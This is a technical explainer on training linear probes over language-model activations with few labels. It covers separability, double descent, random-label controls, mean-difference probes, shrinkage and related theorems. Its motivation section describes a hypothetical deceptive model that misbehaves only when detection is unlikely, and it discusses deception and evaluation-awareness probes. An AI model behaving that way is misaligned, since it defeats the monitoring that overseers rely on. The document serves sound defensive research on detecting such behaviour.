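# Regularization and dimensionality reduction for activation probes trained on few examples

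## Linear probes on activations and why they overfit when labels are few

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, as input. Researchers fit probes to find out whether these activations carry particular information, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true or whether the reply the model is writing is deceptive. For some concepts that matter to AI safety, there may be only a few dozen labeled examples to fit the probe on, or as few as three, while each example has thousands of activations. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones. Statisticians knew about this problem and several remedies for it long before language models existed.

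### Activations, probes and scores

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector it holds at one layer and one token is an activation. Its length, d, varies by model. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) lists the widths of six small open models, which range from 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. To get one vector per sentence, experimenters usually take the last token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens.

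A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by the matching weight, adds the products and b, and classifies the example as positive if the resulting score, w·x + b, is above zero. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two.

The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression. Write the label y as +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The logistic loss over n examples is then

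$$L(w,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 for an example with a score of 0, 0.007 for one whose score is 5 units on the correct side of 0, and 5 for one whose score is 5 units on the wrong side. An optimizer adjusts w and b until the average loss stops falling.

A much cruder method sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. This vector is the mean-difference direction, δ, also called difference-in-means, DiffMean or mass-mean. Computing it requires no optimizer, and the weight on each coordinate depends only on the activations' values at that coordinate.

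δ leaves out the within-class covariance Σ, a d × d matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate among examples of the same class, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. If two coordinates both increase when a text is long, a probe can subtract one from the other to cancel the effect of length, but only if the fitting method has learned that relation from the data. With d = 4,096, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

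Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average. With 3 positives and 4 negatives, there are 12 pairs, and if 11 are in the right order, the AUROC is 0.92.

### Why labels run short

Even a large dataset can have few examples per label if it is divided among many labels. Kavuri and colleagues studied whether activations carry information about the specific misconception behind a student's wrong answer in mathematics. Their question set has 4,370 wrong answers with an annotated misconception, but these cover 1,604 different misconceptions. Most occur only once or twice, and only 23 have at least 15 examples.

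Monitoring for misbehavior is harder still. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) consider a future in which a model produces many examples of acceptable behavior and very few of misalignment. This could happen because training has mostly removed the bad behavior, or because the model is deceptive and misbehaves only when detection is unlikely, in which case researchers can't simply collect more examples. They ask whether a probe trained on only a few verified instances of misbehavior, perhaps one to three, can be reliable. Negative examples are easy to collect, so n, the total number of labeled examples, may reach the thousands with fewer than ten positives.

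### Perfect fits to arbitrary labels

Finding probe weights that give every positive example a score of exactly +1 and every negative example exactly −1 means solving n linear equations in d unknowns, where n is the number of labeled activations and d is their dimension. If n ≤ d and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any set of labels, even one assigned by coin toss. In this case, a training accuracy of 100 percent or a training AUROC of 1 is no evidence that the activations carry the concept.

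The condition on the activations is that they are in general position, meaning that every subset of at most d of them is linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a rather weak requirement. Points drawn independently from a continuous distribution meet it with probability one.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens when n grows past d. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points in general position, a hyperplane through the origin can realize exactly

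$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the argument, which adds one point at a time. If some hyperplane that realizes a labeling of the first n points also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so the labeling extends to two new ones. Otherwise, every hyperplane that realizes the labeling puts the new point on the same side, and the labeling extends to only one. Hyperplanes that must pass through a given point have one fewer dimension to move in, so C(n, d−1) of the labelings double, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). Solving this recurrence gives the sum. In two dimensions, a line through the origin can realize 6 of the 8 labelings of three points and 8 of the 16 labelings of four.

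The count divided by 2ⁿ is the fraction of labelings a hyperplane can realize, and it equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is 1 when n is at most d and, by symmetry, exactly one half when n = 2d. When d is large, it drops steeply around n = 2d. With d = 4,096, a hyperplane can realize about 98 percent of labelings at n = 8,000 and about 1 percent at n = 8,400. A free constant b in the probe adds one term to the sum, as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) sets out, and so has the same effect as one extra dimension.

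Cover's count treats all labelings alike, but real labels depend on the activations. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) analyzes this case for Gaussian data and labels that follow a logistic model. It proves that, as n and d grow together, the data are almost surely separable when d/n is above a critical value and almost surely not separable when it is below. With no signal and balanced classes, the critical value is 1/2, which matches Cover's result. It falls toward zero as the signal grows without limit, so the more strongly the labels depend on the activations, the more examples it takes before a perfect fit becomes impossible. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian data to the wider family of elliptical distributions.

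Some numbers give a feel for the size of the effect. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derive the threshold for two Gaussian classes with identity covariance whose means lie at distance s on either side of the origin:

$$\kappa_\star=\min_{t}\left\{(1+t^2+t^2s^2)\,Q(u)-ts\sqrt{1+t^2}\,\psi(u)\right\},\qquad u=\frac{ts}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

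where ψ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Q its upper tail. Set s = 1. Even the ideal probe then misclassifies 16 percent of examples, because the classes overlap, and κ⋆ comes to about 0.27. Training sets nonetheless remain perfectly separable until n is about 3.7 times d, or some 15,000 examples for d = 4,096.

Unbalanced classes also make a perfect fit easier. When 90 percent of labels are of one kind and there is no signal, Candès and Sur put the threshold at d/n = 0.255, so n has to be nearly four times d before a perfect fit becomes unlikely. Making up for rare positives with plentiful negatives may therefore not be enough to prevent one. In one experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1,750 negative examples to train probes on Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates. If ten positives were added, n would still be less than half of d. The extra negatives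 may well help a probe in other ways, but it could still fit any labeling of those examples perfectly.

Researchers also find separability when they check real activations. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on penalized logistic probes, trained nearly unpenalized linear classifiers on six datasets at 28 layers each and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The paper treats this count as a diagnostic because the solver often failed to converge. But a hyperplane that makes no training errors proves separability even if the solver did not converge, so at least 152 of the cases are separable.

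### Logistic regression on separable data

Separable data leave the logistic loss without a minimum. Take any w and b that classify every training example correctly, and double both. Every score doubles and stays on its correct side, so the loss falls. Double them again and it falls further. It approaches zero and never gets there, which means that no best w exists. Software returns an answer anyway, because it stops after a set number of steps or once the improvement is small enough, and the length of the vector it returns then depends heavily on the stopping rule. (A penalty on the length of w restores a finite solution.)

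For classification only the direction of w matters, and the direction does settle down, very slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that after t steps of plain gradient descent the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat{w}\log t+\rho(t)$$

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. That is the direction of the hyperplane that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, the one a hard-margin support vector machine computes. The reason lies in the exponential tail of the loss. Once every example is on its correct side, the pull of each one on the weights shrinks exponentially with its score. The examples with the smallest scores soon account for nearly all of the remaining gradient, and w turns to accommodate them.

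The distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin one shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The training loss shrinks like 1/t and appears to have converged long before the direction has. Loss on held-out data can even rise while the direction is still improving, because larger weights increase the loss on every example the probe still misclassifies.

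The limiting direction depends on the handful of examples nearest the boundary, which in a small set may be atypical or mislabeled. Soudry and colleagues stress that the drift toward this direction is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimizers such as Adam behave differently, so two unpenalized probes trained on the same data with the same loss can end up pointing in different directions because their software uses different optimizers.

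### The error peak near n = d

As labels are added, the test error of some probes falls, climbs to a peak, and then falls again. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace this observation to 1989 experiments by Vallet and colleagues with minimum-norm least squares. This method fits the labels as numbers and, where many exact fits exist, takes the one with the shortest weight vector w.

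Error peaks where n equals d. Below that point, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the shortest is often a tolerable choice. Each new example constrains the fit further. At n = d only one exact fit is left, and it has to match every noisy label, even along directions in which the examples hardly vary. Fitting a small discrepancy along such a direction takes a very large weight. Past n = d an exact fit no longer exists, and least squares starts to average the noise instead of reproducing it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, explains the peak in terms of the covariance. As n rises toward d, there are more variances to estimate and many of them are small. The classifier depends on their inverses, so small estimation errors have large effects.

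The peak moves with the logistic loss. In simulations with random Gaussian features, *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) finds the peaks for both losses at the point where training loss reaches zero. For logistic regression, that point is the separability threshold, which lies at n = 2d or higher. Deng and colleagues found the second descent of the logistic curve just beyond that threshold, but they varied the number of features rather than the number of examples. Each feature they added carried some signal, which accounts for part of the descent. Maximum-margin classifiers may avoid the peak, since Loog and colleagues cite experiments and analytic results in which these classifiers improve steadily.

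With 20 labels and 4,096 coordinates, a probe has an n/d of about 0.005, which is far from either peak. A probe is more likely to get close to a peak when someone tries to reduce overfitting by first cutting the activations down to k dimensions, then fits it without a penalty and with k close to n.

### Twenty random labels in 4,096 dimensions

Take 20 activations with d = 4,096 and label them by coin toss. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible labelings, and a hyperplane can realize every one of them. Cover's count, with the extra term for a free constant, shows how quickly this changes if the probe can use only a few dimensions:

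| Dimensions available to the probe | Labelings of 20 examples it can fit perfectly | Share of all labelings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 382 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 33,328 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 10 | 709,044 | 68% |
| 19 or more | 1,048,576 | 100% |

A perfect fit along a single direction would be strong evidence, since random labels allow one only about once in 26,000 tries, but in 19 dimensions a perfect fit is guaranteed. The table's probabilities apply only if nobody used the labels to choose the dimensions. Searching 4,096 coordinates for the one that best separates the classes restores much of the probe's freedom to fit random labels.

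A plain mean difference also overfits, even without an optimizer, at least when all coordinates are independent and have variance 1. Each activation then has a squared length of about 4,096, while the inner product of two different activations is typically around 64 in size, positive or negative, so any two are nearly perpendicular. Let w be the sum of the 20 activations, each multiplied by its random label, divided by 4,096. For ten positives and ten negatives, this is the mean difference up to scale. When w scores a training example, that example's own term contributes about 1 on the side of its label, and the other 19 terms together contribute noise of about 0.07, so every training example falls on the correct side by a wide margin. A new activation has no term in the sum, so its score is only noise of about 0.07 with a random sign. Training accuracy is therefore 100 percent and test accuracy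 is 50 percent.

### Random labels as a control

A probe that has memorized its examples can have the same training accuracy as one that has picked up a concept, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to test for memorization. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag out of the 45 in use and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing which word goes with which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

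A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Their accuracy on the real task is nearly equal, but the network may rely much more on memorization. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to ten dimensions, its accuracy fell by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. They also found that a suitable L2 penalty or a smaller hidden layer could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but early stopping (halting training before the fit is complete) did not. Their default training set had almost 40,000 sentences, so this ranking of methods may not hold for 20 examples.

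*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag makes the control task unlike any natural task. It also calls the task rather trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. Replacing the trained language model with a randomly initialized one substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods it compared. Control accuracy evidently depends on how easily a word can be identified from its representation, as well as on the probe's capacity. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

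Carrying the idea over to a probe for deception takes some care. A review of interpretability for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the control task simply as random labels for the inputs. But if each example is a separate text and each gets its own coin toss, nothing in the training set can help with held-out texts. Every probe then has an expected control accuracy of 50 percent, and subtracting 50 from every result is no help to anyone. Random labels are still useful in other ways:

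- Fitting the probe to shuffled labels and looking at its *training* accuracy measures its capacity to memorize. At n below d, an unpenalized probe will score 100 percent.
- Shuffling, refitting and scoring on held-out examples several hundred times shows how far luck can carry the held-out score. Pure guessing gets 14 or more out of 20 right about 6 percent of the time.
- Giving a random label to each topic or scenario, then testing on new texts about the same topics, comes closest to Hewitt and Liang's design. A high score there means that the probe can succeed by recognizing the topic.

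### Effective dimension

Despite these problems, a probe with 20 labels is often useful in practice. Kavuri and colleagues trained probes on fewer than 565 examples divided among 23 misconceptions, using activations with between 2,048 and 4,096 coordinates, and tested them on mathematical topics absent from the training data. Accuracy was between 41 and 47 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for always guessing the most common misconception. The L2 penalty on their probes may have helped, and the signal may have been strong. But there is also reason to think that d is the wrong number to compare with n.

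The coordinates of an activation are not independent and do not all vary equally. A few directions may carry most of the variance while thousands of others barely move. Effective dimension puts a number on this:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

Here tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances along the principal directions of the data, and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. The ratio is d if all d variances are equal, and k if k of them are equal and the rest are zero. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on through all 4,096 directions, the ratio is about 48. This last spectrum is a made-up example, but it shows that the ratio can be far smaller than d.

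If two activations are drawn at random from such data and the mean is subtracted, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d_eff. In the calculation with 20 random labels, 4,096 equal variances gave a typical cosine of 0.016, and the mean difference easily fitted any labels. Random labels are harder to fit with an effective dimension of 48, because the typical cosine rises to about 0.14. The noise from the other 19 examples then grows from 0.07 to about 0.6, against a contribution of about 1 from the example itself, and the mean difference puts roughly one in twenty randomly labeled training examples on the wrong side.

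A low effective dimension does not, however, make data any less separable for an unpenalized probe. Candès and Sur point out that an invertible linear transformation of the data preserves any separating hyperplane, so their threshold is the same for every non-singular covariance. An unpenalized probe can use a direction with a millionth of the variance as well as any other, because it can put a weight of any size on it. The dimension changes only if some directions have exactly zero variance. The activations then lie in a subspace, whose dimension replaces d in Cover's formula. Effective dimension matters for methods that keep the norm of w small, because they can make little use of directions in which the activations vary little.

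*Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) makes the connection explicit for ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty λ. The stability of the fit there depends on the sum

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\mu_i^2}{(\mu_i+c\lambda)^2}$$

where the μᵢ are, up to scale, the variances along the principal directions and c is a positive factor. A direction with variance far above cλ adds 1 to the sum and a direction far below it adds almost nothing, so the penalty decides how many dimensions count. The error peak appears as the whole expression approaches 1. In the accompanying experiments, random projections showed the peak and echo-state networks, a kind of recurrent network whose variances die away quickly, did not. These were not language models, so the experiments support the mechanism and leave open how strongly it operates in activations.

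Evidence from language models is more limited. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples, n, for two models and found that accuracy closely followed a theoretical curve in n/d, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 over 12 settings. But they held d fixed within each setting, so they would have seen the same pattern if accuracy depended on n divided by the effective dimension instead.

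### Four remedies

The mean-difference probe avoids fitting too many free weights by estimating only the two class means. A penalized logistic probe keeps the usual loss and adds an L2 penalty, λ times the squared length of w, or gets a similar effect by stopping training early. Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage pulls the estimate of the covariance Σ toward a simple target, such as a multiple of the identity matrix, then uses the weights Σ⁻¹δ to correct the mean difference δ for correlated coordinates. Dimensionality reduction projects the activations onto k directions before fitting, either those of greatest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA) or those that co-vary most with the label (partial least squares, or PLS). Advocates of these methods disagree about whether a few dozen labeled activations contain anything beyond the two class means that a probe can estimate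 well enough to outweigh the noise this adds.

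## The case for the difference of class means

A probe based on the mean-difference direction δ needs only the two class averages, and a natural threshold is the score of the point midway between them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that computing δ "requires no learning and is closed form". Researchers don't have to choose a penalty, optimizer or stopping rule, so they don't need to hold back scarce labels for tuning, and the same activations always give the same direction.

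Averaging also makes δ fairly stable. With n labels split evenly between the classes, the sampling variance of each coordinate of δ is 4/n times that coordinate's within-class variance, regardless of the other coordinates. One odd example among ten positives shifts the positive mean by a tenth of its distance from the mean of the other nine. Unpenalized logistic regression tends toward the maximum-margin direction, which can depend heavily on that one example.

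Some researchers work with very small training sets. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models can tell a test from real use, derives a direction from 16 contrasting pairs of prompts and evaluates it on four separate datasets.

### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced mass-mean probing while looking for a direction that represents truth in the LLaMA-2 models. Their data were simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. The probe centers the activations, takes their dot product with the difference of class means, δ, and uses the logistic function to convert the result into a probability.

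*The Geometry of Truth* proposes the difference of class means as a probe because logistic regression can miss a feature's direction even when nothing confounds the labels. Suppose truth moves activations along one direction and a second feature, statistically independent of truth, moves them along another. If the two directions are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature.

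Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a drawing, and four points are enough to reproduce it. Suppose true statements start at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the second feature either adds or subtracts (0.9, 1.2). True statements then lie at (1.9, 1.2) and (0.1, −1.2), and false ones at (−0.1, 1.2) and (−1.9, −1.2). The second feature cancels out of both averages, so δ = (2, 0), which is the direction of truth. The maximum-margin direction is (0.8, −0.6), 37 degrees away. It is perpendicular to (0.9, 1.2), so the second feature doesn't affect projections onto it, and all four points are 0.8 from the boundary. Two of them are only 0.1 from the boundary given by δ.

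The tilt is a mistake if the probe is meant to find the direction along which the model represents truth, but it improves classification of new examples from the same distribution, and Marks and Tegmark themselves switch to a covariance-corrected version of their probe for that purpose. On other datasets, they found plain δ about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger models and less accurate in the smallest. These results are weak evidence about probes trained on few labels, since one of the training sets alone used 1,980 statements.

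### Accuracy with n labels

A short calculation gives the accuracy to expect from δ at a given n. Assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and that each has n/2 labels. Put the origin midway between the true class means, which are then δ/2 and −δ/2. The average of n/2 examples has covariance (2/n)Σ, so the estimated difference is δ + ε, where the error ε has covariance (4/n)Σ. A new positive example is δ/2 + z, where z has covariance Σ. Its score is

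$$(\delta+\varepsilon)\cdot\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}+z\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2+\delta\cdot z+\varepsilon\cdot z+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\cdot\delta$$

The first term is the signal. The second is the example's own variation along δ, with variance δᵀΣδ. The third arises because the estimated direction is partly noise and the new example varies along that noise too. Since ε and z are independent, its variance is (4/n) tr Σ². The last term and the error in the estimated midpoint each add only 1/n of δᵀΣδ, or 5 percent at n = 20, and the approximation drops them along with a similarly small correction to the third term. The probe is right when the score is positive, so

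$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta+\tfrac{4}{n}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula treats the sum of the noise terms as Gaussian, which is reasonable when many directions contribute to ε·z.

More labels reduce only the second term under the root. Take ‖δ‖ = 3:

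| Within-class variation | Labels | δᵀΣδ | (4/n) tr Σ² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in all 4,096 directions | 20 | 9 | 819 | 56% |
| Variance 1 in 50 directions that include δ, none elsewhere | 20 | 9 | 10 | 85% |
| Either of these | Unlimited | 9 | 0 | 93% |

The probe needs about 1,640 labels to reach 85 percent in the first case but 20 in the second, although the activations have 4,096 coordinates in both.

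When the classes differ in size, 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ replaces 4/n, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Three positives and 1,750 negatives therefore determine the direction about as well as 12 labels split evenly between the classes, although the threshold needs separate care.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a more general formula that allows the classes to have different covariances. A later brain-imaging study, *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, adds a term for the overlap between the two classes' noise. When the covariances are equal, that version has the same leading terms as the formula above.

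Sorscher and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional variation helps learning from few examples. The table seems to show the opposite because going from 50 directions to 4,096 also multiplies the total variance by 82. When the total variance is fixed, spreading it over more directions shrinks the noise, since tr Σ² equals (tr Σ)² divided by the effective dimension. A total variance of 50 spread evenly over all 4,096 directions would give almost perfect accuracy at n = 20.

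They also tested the method on an image-recognition network with 2,048 features in its final layer. For pairs of objects absent from the network's training, such as coatis and numbats, classifying by the nearer class mean was 98.6 percent accurate on average with five images of each object and 92.0 percent with one. Other common decision rules did no better with so few examples. The result shows that two class means can be nearly enough to classify a trained network's activations, though separating deception from honesty may be much harder than separating two species of animal. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to LLaMA-3-8B.

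### How stable the direction is

A probe can classify well while its direction remains poorly determined. If two researchers each collect n fresh labels, the cosine between their estimates of δ is roughly

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+\tfrac{4}{n}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

In the 50-direction example this is 0.47, even though each probe is about 85 percent accurate. With variance in all 4,096 directions it is 0.01.

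Real activations show a similar gap. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) compared sentiment directions in four open models, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The study repeatedly split 15 topics into two groups, one with 28 pairs and the other with 32, estimated a direction from each group, and measured the cosine between the two directions. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the mean-difference directions had an average cosine of only 0.10, yet a logistic probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of held-out messages correctly.

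Mean differences agreed across the two halves better than logistic weights did in all 23 comparisons, and the 95 percent interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. For English in that model, the cosines were 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for logistic regression. This supports the claim that averaging is stable, but Said and colleagues chose the layers to maximize agreement between mean differences and fixed the logistic penalty at one value. A different penalty or layer might narrow the gap.

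A stable direction can also be the wrong one. In one model, the layer with the best agreement for Yoruba had a cosine of 0.94 between halves, but its direction was almost identical to one for sentence length. If positive examples are consistently longer than negative ones, δ will include length, and adding labels will make the estimate of δ more precise without removing the effect of length.

### Two theorems about ignoring correlations

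*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gives the best-known theoretical argument for simple probes. It compares generative classifiers, which model how each class produces its examples and derive a decision rule from that, with discriminative classifiers such as logistic regression, which fit the decision rule directly. Its generative example is naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class. If each coordinate is Gaussian with the same variance in both classes, the naive Bayes weights are D⁻¹δ, where D is the diagonal of Σ. This is the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, or equivalently the mean difference of standardized activations.

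With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier. But it may need a number of examples proportional to d to get close to that limit, whereas naive Bayes may need only about log d to get close to its own, possibly worse, limit. The reason is that naive Bayes estimates each coordinate's parameters separately, and the chance that any one of them is far off grows slowly with d. Their bound on the error is

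$$\text{error}(n)\le\text{error}(\infty)+G\left(O\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log d}{n}}\right)\right)$$

Here G(τ) is the probability that the classifier trained on unlimited data classifies an example correctly but with a score within τd of zero. Small errors in the parameters can flip such a prediction.

For continuous data, Ng and Jordan assume that inputs lie between 0 and 1, that neither class is vanishingly rare and that no variance is close to zero. The logarithmic rate also requires G to be small, so most scores must lie far from zero. They show that this holds if the class means differ by at least a fixed amount γ in a constant fraction of the coordinates and the coordinates are independent within each class. It still holds with some dependence, as long as the variance of the total score does not grow too fast.

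The logarithmic advantage depends heavily on the requirement that so many coordinates carry signal. For independent coordinates of variance 1, with γ = 0.1 in every coordinate and n = 20, the accuracy formula gives 60 percent at d = 500 and 76 percent at d = 4,096, because every new coordinate adds signal as well as noise. If ‖δ‖ instead stays at 3 as d grows, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d, and the logarithmic advantage disappears. Which case better describes a concept such as deception is an empirical question.

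The comparison also uses a weak form of logistic regression. In their experiments on 15 standard datasets, Ng and Jordan used logistic regression without a penalty, and when the training data were separable, they picked separating hyperplanes at random. Naive Bayes usually did better at small n, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as n grew, as predicted. They acknowledge that regularization often improves logistic regression but leave it out of their analysis, so their result is not evidence against a penalized probe.

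Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, made the comparison with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the full covariance. Their opponent is again unregularized. When d exceeds n, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so they substitute the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions where the training examples vary. They assume:

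- two equally likely Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ
- eigenvalues of Σ between two positive constants that do not depend on d
- a distance between the classes, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), of at least c
- class means whose coordinates die away along the list at a known rate

Under these conditions, they study the worst-case error over all permitted means and covariances. As d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of LDA goes to one half, the same as guessing. Naive Bayes has a much better guarantee if log d is small compared with n. Its worst-case accuracy approaches

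$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{K_0}}{1+K_0}\,c\right)$$

where K₀ is the largest ratio of the biggest to the smallest eigenvalue that the *correlation* matrix can have. Uncorrelated coordinates give K₀ = 1 and an accuracy of Φ(c/2), the best possible. For c = 3, that is 93 percent. The guarantee falls to 81 percent at K₀ = 10, 70 percent at 30 and 62 percent at 100.

The failure of LDA is easy to see when Σ is the identity matrix. With 20 labels, the estimated covariance has rank 18, and the pseudo-inverse confines the probe to a random 18-dimensional subspace. In 4,096 dimensions, this subspace captures on average 0.4 percent of the squared length of δ. If ‖δ‖ = 3, no probe in a typical such subspace can be more than about 54 percent accurate.

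Plain δ reaches only 56 percent accuracy in the same setting, so avoiding the covariance gains very little. The stronger guarantee for naive Bayes depends on the last assumption in the list, that the coordinates of the means decay at a known rate. This lets Bickel and Levina shrink the later coordinates of the estimated means toward zero, which removes most of the noise. With ordinary averages instead, naive Bayes would also fall to 50 percent as d/n grows, if ‖δ‖ is fixed and the variances are all one. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such order, so the theorem is better evidence against unregularized LDA than for the plain mean difference.

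### Erasing and editing a concept

Two further results single out δ without assuming that the data are Gaussian. The first is a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark restate. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, including the logistic loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. Equal class means give equal average scores, so always predicting that shared average does at least as well. Removing the component of every activation along the true δ makes the class means equal and so erases the concept for linear predictors in this sense.

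The theorem rules out linear probes that beat chance on loss, but not on accuracy, so the summary people often give, "no linear probe beats chance", is too broad. Suppose a positive example scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, while a negative example scores −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean score of zero, yet a threshold at zero is right 90 percent of the time and the AUROC is 0.81. The rare errors are so large that no rescaling of the score beats a constant on logistic loss. The theorem is also about population means, so removing a δ estimated from 20 labels leaves some of the concept behind.

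The second result, from Belrose's blog post for the research group EleutherAI, is about changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. Suppose the model reads the concept from an activation x through some linear function β·x + α. Adding a unit vector u, multiplied by a positive amount a, changes this reading by aβ·u. If β were known, the best u would point along β, but β is unknown, and the concept as the model represents it may not quite match the labels.

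The only assumption about β is that the model's readout predicts the labels with lower loss than a constant does. Every such β has a positive dot product with δ, and any β with a positive dot product becomes a valid readout after suitable rescaling and shifting, so the candidates fill the whole half-space on δ's side. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some candidate β points far enough against that component that the edit moves the model's reading in the wrong direction. Only u = δ/‖δ‖ moves the reading in the right direction for every candidate, so it is the worst-case optimal direction to add. This guarantees the sign of the change but no minimum size, since β may be almost perpendicular to δ.

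Neither result shows that δ is the best detector. The erasure theorem identifies what to remove to leave no linear signal, and the editing theorem addresses the case where β is unknown. Someone building a detector can measure performance against labels, and for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ. The EleutherAI post leaves the success of δ at reading out concepts to future work.

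### Noise shared across coordinates

Critics object that the mean difference uses only the two class means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a logistic probe optimizes classification over all the training activations and may therefore find a direction that separates the classes better.

If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is added to both coordinates in the four-point example, δ classifies only 80 percent of new examples correctly, even when the class means are known exactly. The tilted direction (0.8, −0.6) classifies 98 percent correctly. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so δ gives it no weight. But that coordinate records the second feature, and subtracting that feature's effect on the first coordinate requires it. Sorscher and colleagues make the general point that when noise lies along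 the line between the class means, a classifier that uses only those means makes errors even with unlimited training examples.

Bickel and Levina show that their own rule, naive Bayes, can fail in the extreme case where every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation. As d grows, the largest eigenvalue grows while the others stay fixed, and the worst-case accuracy falls toward chance. With a correlation of just 0.1 and d = 4,096, K₀ is about 456, and the guaranteed accuracy at c = 3 is 56 percent. That figure is for the worst possible δ. If δ is perpendicular to the shared noise and all variances are equal, ignoring the correlations does not reduce accuracy once the means are known.

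Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, found that logistic regression with an L2 penalty detected concepts such as humor and appropriateness in language models better than the mean difference did. But they trained on 384 examples per concept and took up to 16 activations from each, which is far more data than 20 labels provide.

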